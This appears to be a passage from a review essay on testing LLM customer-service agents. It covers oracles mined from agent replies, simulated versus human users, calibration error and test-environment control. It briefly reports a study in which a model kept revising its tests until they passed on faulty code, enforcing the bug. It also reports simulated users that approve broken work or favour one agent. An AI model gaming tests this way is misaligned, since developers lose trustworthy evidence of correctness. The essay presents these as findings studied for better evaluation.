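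### Taking the policy from the agent's own replies

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool for testers who have no access to the agent's policy and can only chat with the agent. A language model labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, such as asking for confirmation, and the tool links activities that follow one another into a graph. AgentEval then writes tests for the points where the agent should check something before it goes on.

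In one session, an airline agent asked whether to cancel a reservation and cancelled it only after the tester said yes. A test of this behavior might have the customer say yes before the agent asks. A judge model then decides from the visible messages alone whether the agent behaved correctly. On four agents from the latest τ-bench release, AgentEval's tests covered an average of 39 to 46 different checks per agent, with false alarm rates of 3% to 7%.

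The graph shows where an agent checks something but not what the agent ought to do there, so the model that writes the test has to supply the expectation. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, take the expectation from the agent's own words instead. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations.
2. A model extracts statements from the agent's replies. Each statement gives one condition and the behavior to expect when it holds, and a second check removes statements that the reply doesn't support.
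3. A model writes a plain test for each of the highest-ranked statements.
4. The same model writes transformed tests, each of which combines a statement with one of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required input. The change can move the customer's request to the other side of the rule.
5. A runner sends the messages to the agent, and a judge model returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

Suppose the airline's assistant says it can't refund a ticket because it was bought more than 24 hours ago. The statement would be that the assistant refuses refunds after 24 hours. A plain test asks for a refund on an old ticket and expects a refusal. A transformed test might ask about a ticket bought this morning and expect the assistant to agree, but only if some reply in the exploratory conversations supports that expectation.

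In one of the paper's experiments, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 possible pairs, of which a run could try only 400. AdaT² picks the statement least similar to those it has already used for a transformed test. It then picks the instruction k with the highest score:

f(k) = q(θₖ) · q(μₖ) · γᵐ

Here θₖ is the probability that the instruction applies to a statement, and μₖ is the average reward from the judge's verdicts. A pass gives the highest reward, an inconclusive verdict gives 0.5 and a fail gives 0. The function q estimates both θₖ and μₖ optimistically, so instructions with few trials still get tried. The last factor discourages repetition by halving the score with every attempt, since γ is 0.5 and m is the number of earlier attempts with the instruction.

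Lin and colleagues checked which tests were right using an auditor, a language model that could read everything hidden from the tester, including the agent's prompt, tool code and knowledge base. The auditor agreed with a human expert on 85% of 60 sampled tests. The comparison included a direct baseline, in which a model reads the same exploratory conversations and writes tests without extracting statements first. The table gives the percentage of all tests that were valid and whose expected behavior the agent's documents define.

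| Agent | AdaT² | AgentEval | Direct baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 83.3% | 55.6% | 59.5% |
| Banking | 81.7% | 68.1% | 78.8% |
| Retail | 77.2% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Telecom | 62.7% | 47.7% | 52.1% |

Another 22% to 36% of AgentEval's tests were reasonable checks of behavior that follows from general knowledge, mostly ordinary conversational habits such as asking for a missing value. If these tests count as valid, AgentEval scores higher than AdaT² on three of the four agents. The choice between the two measures is part of the same dispute, since the stricter one accepts only tests whose expected behavior has a written source.

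Lin and colleagues also made eight faulty copies of the airline agent and eight of the retail agent, each with one passage of its policy rewritten. AdaT² detected all eight airline faults and four of the retail faults. AgentEval detected five airline faults and two retail faults, and the direct baseline detected six and one. AdaT² had more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, which probably explains part of its lead. All three methods missed the same four retail faults, including one about which reasons the agent should accept for canceling an order.

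These results show that an agent's replies reveal much of its policy. But AdaT² and AgentEval each tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of the rules they covered, and testing one side can't show whether the agent applies the rule or refuses everyone. Some tests also check only what the agent says about a rule. In one, a customer asks whether she may move just one of two flights to economy, and the agent passes by saying no. The test doesn't show whether the agent would make the change anyway.

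### When the agent breaks its policy

AdaT² uses the agent's actual replies as the standard for how it should behave. Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent follows its policy in most conversations, so its replies mostly show the expected behavior.

Suppose the airline's assistant applies a 48-hour limit instead of 24. It tells every tester that the limit is 48 hours, and the extracted statement repeats the error. In a test with a ticket bought 30 hours ago, the expected result is then a refund, and the assistant passes by granting one. When a developer later corrects the limit, the test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

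The planted faults don't show how often this happens. Lin and colleagues built the test suites from the original agents, then ran them on the faulty copies. The result of eight out of eight therefore measures how well the suites detect faults added later to a mostly sound agent.

AdaT² can still find some faults that were there from the start. On the original agents, 15 runs of valid tests failed, and a human expert confirmed a fault in 12 of them. The method can find such a fault when an agent states a rule correctly in one conversation and breaks it in another. If a fault appears in every conversation, the method has no correct reply to learn from. Rewarding passes also steers it away from instructions that expose faults, although 10 of the 12 confirmed faults came from transformed tests.

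It is hard to say how safe the assumption is. Cao, Driouich and Thomas found that many τ-bench runs that passed the official check still broke the policy somewhere. This doesn't refute the assumption, because an agent can break one rule in a conversation and state ten others correctly, but it does suggest that someone should read the extracted statements before using them. A person who knows the policy could spot "48 hours" in a list of 126 statements fairly quickly.

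Research on ordinary code gives a better idea of the risk. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that models tend to judge a test by what the code does. In one case, a model rejected a test because the method was "expected" to return −2, a value the model had taken from the code.

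Tests that enforce a fault can stay in a project for a long time. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and had a language model write tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed it. This imbalance arose partly because the model kept revising each test until it passed on the code it was given. But common test generators also keep only tests that pass on the given code, so they would have discarded the few that revealed a fault. Between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history studied.

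One remedy is to hide the code from the model when it writes tests. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had a model describe what a method was meant to do, then write tests from the description alone. This reduced the number of tests that asserted buggy behavior as correct and increased the number that found bugs. Showing the code alongside the description removed most of the benefit.

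The remedy works when a model can infer the intended behavior. One of the buggy methods was supposed to compare two pieces of text but treated "abc" and "abc" as different when the program stored them differently. A model can identify this bug from the method's purpose. But an airline's refund limit is a business decision. A model may infer a limit of 24 hours from what other airlines do, but this airline may have chosen a different one.

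Using another program to determine the right answer can also give misleading results. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) examines a method for improving tests for programming problems by altering their inputs. When the output of a single accepted program defined the right answer, the altered tests seemed to raise fault detection by 11 to 13 percentage points. After the researchers removed tests on which other accepted programs disagreed, the change was between −1.5 and 2.2 points.

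Most of the removed tests had inputs that the problem didn't allow. Two human reviewers both judged about 94% of these inputs invalid and about 4% valid. An airline that relies on one other assistant to decide which answers are correct could make the same error with requests that its policy doesn't cover.

### Criteria that change while people grade

These results are strong evidence against having a program infer the expected behavior from what the system does. But the second camp's claim is about people, who can read a reply and reject it.

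The best-known evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024). The researchers asked nine practitioners to develop automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants graded outputs as good or bad while a tool proposed checks and compared them with the grades. The researchers found that people needed criteria to grade outputs but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. They called the resulting changes "criteria drift".

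The drift took two forms. Some participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require this of only most names. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

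When participants add a criterion for a failure nobody had foreseen, they have learned something. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. They may have realized the original rule was too strict for their purpose, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could manage. If they lowered it, they did by hand what AdaT² does with a noncompliant agent. The study's results don't show which happened, because nobody had established which outputs were actually acceptable.

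The study was also small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the changes depended on which outputs people saw. A new model would produce new outputs, which might change the criteria again.

Later work has found similar changes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) had domain experts, lay users and a language model write criteria before and after seeing outputs. Some themes became less common afterwards, perhaps because concrete outputs narrowed people's attention. The study raises the same doubt about whether this is genuine drift or a reaction to the particular outputs shown. For example, a developer who reads 20 polite refusals may write four criteria about tone and forget that the assistant must not change the booking.

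People can also judge the same thing differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The overall ratings scored 0.59 on a measure where 1 means perfect consistency. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, so much of the variation may be noise rather than a shift in standards. The weight researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. If this holds for conversations, a developer's list of criteria may last longer than the pass mark for each one, which is another reason to prefer yes-or-no criteria that leave little to interpretation.

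*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of criteria written with and without seeing attempts, using spreadsheet tasks. In one example, the request is to add a column of totals. One attempt enters formulas and another pastes in the same numbers. Both satisfy a rubric that asks for correct totals, but only the formulas will update when the data change. This difference is easy to miss when writing the rubric in advance, but obvious when the two attempts are side by side.

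Rubrics from a method that uses attempts at the task passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet alone. The method also had access to the reference solution, so the improvement can't be attributed to the attempts alone. Revising the rubrics after a single attempt made no difference to the grading, but attempts by three different models exposed other problems. Reviewer models examined 19 of the resulting changes and judged that 11 made the rubric better and four made it worse. In 11 of the 19 tasks, the reference solution was wrong. Some revised rubrics accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

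So reading attempts can help developers correct a bad specification, but it can also lead them to write a shared error into a good one. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) takes a middle position, with developers refining the test set and the written policy together. After reading the transcript about the bank, the airline would add a rule to the assistant's policy as well as a criterion to the test. Whoever judges the next transcript could then rely on the written rule and not only on one developer's reaction.

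### What would settle the matter

Reading replies is a good way to discover requirements, but a reply is not evidence of its own correctness. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide whether the behavior is acceptable. Once that person writes the decision down, it is a specification for every later run. It is still unclear how much people miss when they write criteria first, and how often reading replies leads them to excuse a fault.

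An experiment could measure both. Researchers would plant faults in an airline assistant, including an incorrect 48-hour refund limit, before anyone had talked to it. One group of developers would write criteria from the policy alone, and another would also read 50 of the assistant's conversations. Both sets of criteria would then be used to grade new conversations, and airline staff who had seen neither set would decide which conversations had actually failed. If the group that read conversations catches more of the unforeseen failures and is just as strict about the planted ones, there is little reason to insist on writing all the criteria first. If that group starts to accept the 48-hour limit, the first camp's worry applies to people as well as programs.

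The missing experiment for AdaT² is simpler. Lin and colleagues already have 16 faulty agents, so they could run the exploratory conversations on those. They could then count how many of the resulting tests expose the planted fault, and how many pass while the fault is present but fail once it is repaired.

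## Can scripted or simulated users stand in for real ones?

Every test needs a user to talk to the assistant and produce a conversation for the oracle to judge. The user's messages have to fit the assistant's replies, so messages written in advance can stop making sense as the conversation goes on.

Suppose the script for the refund test sends a request for a refund, then a booking reference, then a plea about a sick mother. This works if the assistant asks for the reference after the first message. If a new version can already see the booking and refuses at once, the script still sends the reference, "K7QF2P", next. The assistant will probably ask what the customer means, and the test will fail even though that is a good reply.

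*Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (Rapisarda, Clerissi et al., 2025) gives an example from a currency converter. One test opened with "now into Euros", which means nothing unless the user has already named an amount. The chatbot correctly reported invalid parameters, but the test failed. In another test, the user first asked to convert 30 dollars, the chatbot asked for the target currency, and the user's reply of "now into Euros" got the right answer.

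Scripts still suit an intent-based chatbot, which asks its questions in a fixed order. If the order changes, the developer may well want a test to fail. Scripts also send the same messages in every run, so any difference between two versions comes from the chatbot. But a language-model agent may ask for the booking reference first in one run and the surname first in the next, so no single script fits both.

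### Generating scripts automatically

A hand-written script covers only the conversations that someone thought of. Several tools therefore generate scripts for task-based chatbots.

Botium can run hand-written tests and also generate tests from a chatbot's design files. It follows the chatbot's flows, combining the training phrases for each intent with the developer's replies. The chatbot has already learned from these phrases, so passing the tests is weak evidence that it can handle new ones.

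Charm rewords Botium's tests by swapping in synonyms or by translating sentences into another language and back. "I want my money back" might become "I would like to recover my money", which may not be in the training data of the airline's chatbot.

Rapisarda and colleagues' tool, CTG (Chatbot Test Generator), also starts from Botium's tests, but it interacts with the running chatbot while it builds new ones. It sends a message, records the reply and looks up what a user could say next. When the chatbot asks for a value, such as a type of appointment, CTG creates a separate test for each value the chatbot accepts. After each conversation it cleans up, for example by deleting new calendar events.

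Tracer needs no design files. Sotillo del Horno, del Pozzo and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Exploration of Conversational Agents for the Synthesis of Testing Profiles*, describe how it explores a deployed chatbot from the outside. The tool's documentation, *TRACER*, gives the steps:

1. Tracer sends a few confusing messages to find out what the chatbot says when it doesn't understand.
2. A language model holds several conversations with the chatbot, by default three of up to eight turns each. If the chatbot doesn't understand a message, the model rephrases it once and then changes the subject.
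3. After each conversation, the model lists what the chatbot seems able to do, and later conversations explore these functions further.
4. The model merges duplicate functions and works out which depend on others.
5. It writes user profiles, with goals and details, for a separate program that simulates users.

Tracer can thus discover that an airline chatbot handles refunds, but it can only try what its own model thinks of asking.

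### What the generated tests catch

Rapisarda and colleagues compared Botium, Charm and CTG on seven open-source Dialogflow chatbots. They ran every test 15 times and examined the failures to see whether the test itself was at fault. They also measured coverage, which is the share of intents the tests activated and the share of accepted entity values they used. They then seeded 97 faults, such as a missing intent or a renamed entity, and counted how many each tool's tests detected. The third row of the table shows the second row's results recalculated with equal weight for each chatbot.

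| | Botium | Charm | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Correct tests | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| Correct tests, average over chatbots | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| Intents covered | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| Entity values covered | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| Seeded faults detected | 46 of 97 | 44 of 97 | 55 of 97 |

CTG's 95% is high largely because two chatbots account for 429 of its 546 tests. Weighting each chatbot equally shrinks CTG's lead over Charm from 13 percentage points to about 5. Charm produced a higher share of correct tests than CTG for the weather chatbot (82% against 60%) and the appointment scheduler (100% against 57%).

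"Correct" also has a narrow meaning here. CTG uses its recorded replies as a regression oracle, so a test that expects a wrong reply will pass all 15 runs and count as correct. As in the AdaT² experiment, the faults were seeded after the recording. The results therefore support using CTG to detect changes in a chatbot that already works.

Even for that purpose, CTG missed 42 of the 97 faults. All three tools mostly generate requests that the chatbot should understand, so they rarely trigger the fallback intent. Real customers trigger it often, for example by asking the airline's chatbot to refund half a ticket or to send the refund to a cousin.

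Seven chatbots make a small sample, and Clerissi, Micucci and colleagues have planned a much larger study. It covers 45 chatbots, 15 each from Rasa, Dialogflow and Amazon Lex, and five tools: Botium, Charm, CTG, Tracer and Asymob TCG, which generates Botium tests that aim for high coverage. The study has five questions:

- How many of the generated tests are correct?
- How much of the possible conversation do they explore?
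- How much of the code and services behind the chatbot do they use?
- How reliable are their oracles?
- How often does the same test give different results on the same chatbot?

The third question matters most for refunds, since a test can activate the refund intent without reaching the code that checks the fare. To answer it, the researchers plan to count the different sequences of operations that the tests trigger. They will treat calls with different kinds of values as different operations, so a refund request for an old ticket and one for a new ticket could count separately.

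The researchers registered this plan in February 2026, before running the experiments, so they can't choose favorable measures afterwards. Results don't seem to be out yet. They won't compare all five tools directly, because Charm and CTG run only on Dialogflow and Tracer runs only on Rasa.

### Customers with a goal and some facts

A simulated user avoids the script's main problem by reading each of the assistant's replies before responding. Early simulated users followed rules. One playing a customer might hold a booking reference and a purchase date, give each when the assistant asks for it, and repeat its request after a refusal. Later programs learned such behavior from recorded dialogues. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes language models that play a persona as the current state of the art.

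The developer gives the language model a goal and some facts in plain words. For the refund test, the developer could write, "You bought a non-refundable ticket three weeks ago, your booking reference is K7QF2P, and you want your money back. If the assistant refuses, say that your mother is in the hospital."

The instruction also needs to specify when the simulated customer should give up. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that τ-bench's simulated customer ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. In the refund test, a correct assistant never lets the customer achieve that goal, so without a stopping rule the two could argue until the program ends the conversation.

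One reason to use simulated users is the cost of real ones. In one experiment with human customers, researchers expected each participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. At that rate, 1,000 refund conversations would take roughly 150 to 170 hours of people's time, and the airline would have to pay people to repeat them after the next update. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) add in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that comparisons with real users are hard to repeat.

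Simulated users can also reach situations that ordinary conversations rarely produce. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity Guided User Simulation* presents a method that saves the state of the agent and its environment partway through a conversation, then continues from that point in several ways. An airline could save the state just after the refusal and try 50 customer reactions without repeating the opening each time.

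The best argument for using simulated customers, though, is that they don't have to be typical to be useful. If the assistant grants the forbidden refund to a simulated customer, the airline has found a real fault, even if the customer was unnaturally polite. Realism matters more when the airline wants to know how often the assistant will fail, or which of two assistants will serve its customers better.

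Even the first use requires the simulated customer to stick to the facts it was given. If it says it bought the ticket this morning, or doesn't mention the sick mother, the run no longer tests what the developer intended. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user broke its own instructions in nearly a quarter of τ-bench runs that counted as successes. A passing run may therefore not have tested the hard part, so someone has to check both sides of the transcript.

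### Success rates with simulated and human customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured how much an agent's score depends on the model that simulates the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of up to 3.5 points, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a developer who changed simulators between two releases could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

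It's unclear why Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest score. It may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the published tasks during training.

The researchers then ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each level and recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant read the instructions for four of these 18 tasks and played the customer in chats with the agent. Most groups had about 40 participants.

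To compare the two kinds of customer, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate on tasks at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Suppose there are two equally weighted levels, easy and hard. With simulated customers, the agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. With human customers, it succeeds on 60% and 30%. The error is ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 points. The average success rates, 50% and 45%, differ by only 5 points because the overestimate on easy tasks partly cancels the underestimate on hard ones.

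The real results for US participants were similar. The agent succeeded in 50% of the simulated conversations and 45.2% of the human ones, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If a task failed all five times, any change with a new group of customers has to be an improvement, and the reverse is true of a task that always succeeded. Five more simulated runs would have shown how much error to expect from chance.

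A second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of that baseline. In three separate batches, 451 people played the customer in all 165 airline and retail tasks. The calibration error between batches was 8.1 points. With GPT-4o as the simulated customer it was 9.6, hardly worse than swapping one group of people for another, but with GPT-5.1 it was 17.2. Simulators therefore differ a great deal in how well they predict success rates, and the newer model isn't always the better choice.

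### Who the simulated customer resembles

Seshadri and colleagues' US participants included White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part.

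Calibration was also worse for AAVE speakers, with an error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for Standard American English speakers but more than 10 points too high for AAVE speakers. Errors for participants aged 18 to 34 from India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 15.6 to 18.9 points, which either fell between those of the two groups or matched that of AAVE speakers the same age. The agent's success rates, however, didn't differ significantly between countries.

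The study can't isolate dialect as the cause, because the two US groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways that the adjustment didn't cover. Whatever the cause, the airline's assistant can score well on a test suite whose simulated customers all write like GPT-4o and still serve some real customers badly.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who had caused the failure. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of cases and the user alone in 40%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5% and the user in 62.2%. Seshadri and colleagues think this difference reflects the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people bring to a conversation.

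This is only partly convincing, because the participants were playing a role. Someone told to want a shorter skateboard made of bamboo may forget the bamboo, but a customer who actually wants one won't. Paid participants are better evidence of how people write than of how well people pursue their own goals.

### Politeness, disclosure and pushback

Several studies from 2026 examine how simulated customers behave differently from real ones. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, 39.2% of simulated customers' messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of people's messages. Simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often (18.8% of messages against 9.8%). The number of turns and message length were similar.

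Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers cooperate too readily, give too much information at the start and rarely complain when the agent makes a mistake. They call this an "easy mode". They also scored how closely simulators resemble people on an index from 0 to 100, which combines six measures: style, disclosure, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, success rates and ratings of the agent. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when people were measured against other people.

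For a more natural comparison, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, summarized what users had wanted in 1,000 real chatbot conversations and had simulated users pursue the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while language models that were simply given a persona wrote between 309 and 2,102. These models also gave more personal details about their personas and much more positive feedback.

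A simulated customer may make the refund test easier to pass by giving the booking reference, fare type and purchase date in its first message. An assistant that never looks up the booking can then still get the answer right. A real customer may write only "refund pls", so the assistant has to find out which ticket they mean.

Every participant in the τ-bench studies was told to want something, so these studies can't show how real customers lose interest. Chen examined this using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen stopped real conversations partway, had a simulator write the next message, and compared it with what the customer wrote. A language model labeled both messages using the same procedure.

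The simulated messages showed almost the same level of interest as the real ones for customers who eventually paid, but too much interest for those who didn't. The non-paying customers' real messages expressed resistance 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient lowered the average level of interest, but made it too low for customers who went on to buy.

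Whether a refusal passes the test can depend on how soon the customer leaves. If the assistant says only "Sorry, that's not possible", many real customers would give up and never learn the reason. A simulated customer is likely to ask why, which gives the assistant a second chance to mention the 24-hour limit and pass.

Simulated users can push back more often than real ones, whether the assistant challenges or endorses what they believe. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at real conversations in which the assistant did one or the other. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while a GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

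The simulator's pushback seemed to depend on whether the assistant was right. After challenges that a judge model considered correct, the simulator pushed back 21.1% of the time and real users 19.3%. After challenges it considered incorrect, the simulator pushed back 48.8% of the time and real users 23.8%. Huang didn't plan this comparison in advance, and the judge came from the same family of models as the simulator, so the two may assess correctness in similar ways.

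If the pattern holds for customer service, the refund test can miss errors that would mislead real customers. When the assistant falsely says that the flight has already left, a simulated customer will often object, and the assistant may then correct itself. A real customer is more likely to believe the assistant and miss the Friday flight.

### Making simulated users more realistic

One remedy is to train a model on what real users write, as *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) did with small models and real customer chats from a telecommunications company. A program could easily tell real conversations from simulated ones when GPT-4o-mini had written the customer's part. After training on the real chats, a model with half a billion parameters produced output that clearly overlapped with the real messages.

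Training a simulator on real conversations helps less when they differ from the ones it has to simulate. UserLM was trained on real people's messages to a general chatbot. In Liu, Yun and colleagues' comparison, which drew partly on the same source, it made about as many language errors as real users. It wrote 90 words per conversation, closer to real users' 150 than any prompted model came. But as a τ-bench customer it scored only 62.0 on Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index, below most of the general-purpose models. It seems to have learned to write like a chatbot user without learning to carry out a customer's task.

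*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains a simulator with rewards for realism and for keeping to its role. Some of the criteria used for the rewards are also used for the final scores, so a high score partly shows that the simulator learned those criteria. The researchers also test whether its simulated customers expose weaknesses in a customer-service agent, which is a more independent check.

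Changing the instruction takes less work than training, but its effects are hard to predict. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite expressions sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these changes may be noise because the groups were small.

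Seshadri and colleagues also recommend reporting results for several simulating models, which at least shows how much a score depends on the choice of model. If the airline's assistant scores 67% with one simulated customer and 76% with another, a claimed 5-point improvement between releases is credible only if both were tested with the same simulator. But if every simulating model is more polite than real customers, the scores will be similar and still misrepresent how the assistant performs with real customers.

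### Testing the tests of simulators

Improving a simulator requires a way to measure its quality. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested existing measures by deliberately adding flaws to simulated users. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on tasks such as web apps and documents, and had a simulated user replay each session with a new agent. They then repeated the replay with one of ten flaws added, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal, stopping too early or favoring a particular agent. A good measure should give the flawed version a lower score.

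They adapted four existing sets of measures to these sessions, and none detected more than six of the ten failures. All four missed favoritism toward one agent, which can change the ranking of the agents under test. The set based on Zhou, Sun and colleagues' work detected none of the ten. A simulator could therefore score close to the human 92.7 on their index and still be useless for comparing two assistants.

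Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures caught all ten failures. This is limited evidence, because they also chose the failures, and customer service may produce others that aren't on their list. Their approach checks whether the simulated users rank agents correctly, whether they resemble real users as a group, and whether each one keeps the goal, limits and manner of the person it represents. None of the six simulators they tried was best at all three. The one that ranked agents most accurately was not the most lifelike, so a tester has to decide which property the test needs.

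An airline with records of past refund requests can compare real and simulated customers itself, using the method that Chen and Huang both relied on. It would cut each conversation just after the refusal, have the simulator write the customer's next message, and count how often real and simulated customers leave, ask why, or argue. If a third of real customers leave and no simulated ones do, the airline can instruct a third of its simulated customers to leave. But the records only cover the old assistant's replies. If the new assistant refuses in a very different way, the airline won't know how customers react until some of them have read the new refusal.

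## How closely must the test environment match real use?

Even with a lifelike simulated customer, the assistant usually works with simulated bookings and tools, and perhaps a simulated phone line. The tester has to decide how closely these must match the real ones.

Suppose a volunteer runs the refund test on the airline's live systems, phoning from a busy street, and the assistant can't find the booking. It may have misheard the reference, the booking service may have been slow, or someone may have changed the record that morning. The volunteer can't repeat the call under the same conditions to find out which. A typed test with a small, fixed database avoids all three problems, so its failures are repeatable and much easier to trace. But it can't detect speech recognition errors, such as mishearing "K7QF2P" as "K7QS2P".

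A tester can reduce this trade-off between control and realism by recording the street noise and playing the same recording in every run. The trade-off then remains only for conditions that nobody thought to record.

### What to fix and what to vary

Each part of the environment can stay the same across runs or change on purpose.

| Part of the environment | How to fix it | What to vary in the refund test |
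|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | Start from a saved conversation | Whether the assistant has already refused once |
| Account data | Load the same records before each run | Fare type, insurance, a second booking |
| Tools and their errors | Replace outside services with imitations | Slow replies, missing data |
| Date and time | Freeze the clock | Just before and just after the 24-hour limit |
| Audio channel | Replay the same sounds | Accents, street noise, dropped sound |

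The airline policy in τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench, shows how much depends on the account data. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, print the policy in full. The agent may cancel a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or the customer's travel insurance covers the reason. The same message, "I want my money back", therefore needs different responses:

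| Booking record | Right response |
|---|---|
| Basic economy, bought three weeks ago, no insurance | Refuse |
| The same ticket, bought this morning | Cancel and refund |
| Bought three weeks ago, but business class | Cancel and refund |
| Bought three weeks ago, first flight already flown | Transfer to a person |

Insurance could also make the plea about the sick mother relevant, because it covers cancellation for health reasons. The policy doesn't specify whose health counts, so a developer has to decide that before a test with an insured customer can have a right answer.

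The test environment also needs a fixed date. Otherwise, if a developer writes a test on Monday for a ticket bought that morning, the expected refund will be wrong by Wednesday. τ²-bench fixes the date by stating in the policy that the current time is 15:00 on May 15, 2024. This works as long as every tool uses that date too. If a tool reads the computer's clock, the agent will get two dates that are years apart.

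### An early case for preserving the whole state

The need to preserve earlier turns came up long before language-model agents. Farrow and Dzikovska (2009), in *Context-Dependent Regression Testing for Natural Language Processing*, tested BEETLE, a system that taught basic electricity through typed conversation. It had twelve components, including a parser, a planner that chose how to respond to the student, and a text generator. A component's correct output often depended on the conversation so far and on the system's knowledge of the world. Farrow and Dzikovska therefore argued that testing one component on a saved input was of limited value, and that a test had to preserve the state of the entire system.

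In one test, a tutoring system asks whether some light bulbs behaved as the student expected, and the student answers "no". The tutor should point out that the student's second prediction was wrong, because the student said the bulbs would be off and they are lit. The tutor can't work this out from the word "no" alone, because the right reply depends on a prediction from several turns earlier and on what the circuit did.

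The CONTEST tool records a student's whole session and replays it through the full system. Replaying everything could make failures hard to trace, so each component also records a short summary of its own decision. Each test compares only the summaries from the component being tested, so a badly worded hint can't fail a test of whether the system understood the student. An airline could do much the same by separately logging which booking reference its assistant heard, which booking it opened and what it decided.

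Farrow and Dzikovska gave up some realism for this. Students typed their answers because recognizing complex spoken sentences would have added problems. BEETLE's components also followed fixed rules, so a replayed session matched the original unless someone had changed the system. With a language-model agent, recorded messages have the same problem as scripts. The tester can instead load the saved conversation as history and let the agent and a simulated customer continue from there.

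### Resetting the environment

One run can change the environment for the next. Suppose the assistant wrongly refunds a ticket in the first run and nobody restores the booking. In the second run, the record already shows a refund, so the assistant tells the customer this and leaves the booking unchanged. A final-state check that compares the booking before and after the conversation passes this run. Ten runs could produce one failure and nine passes, even if the assistant would have wrongly granted the refund every time had the booking been restored between runs.

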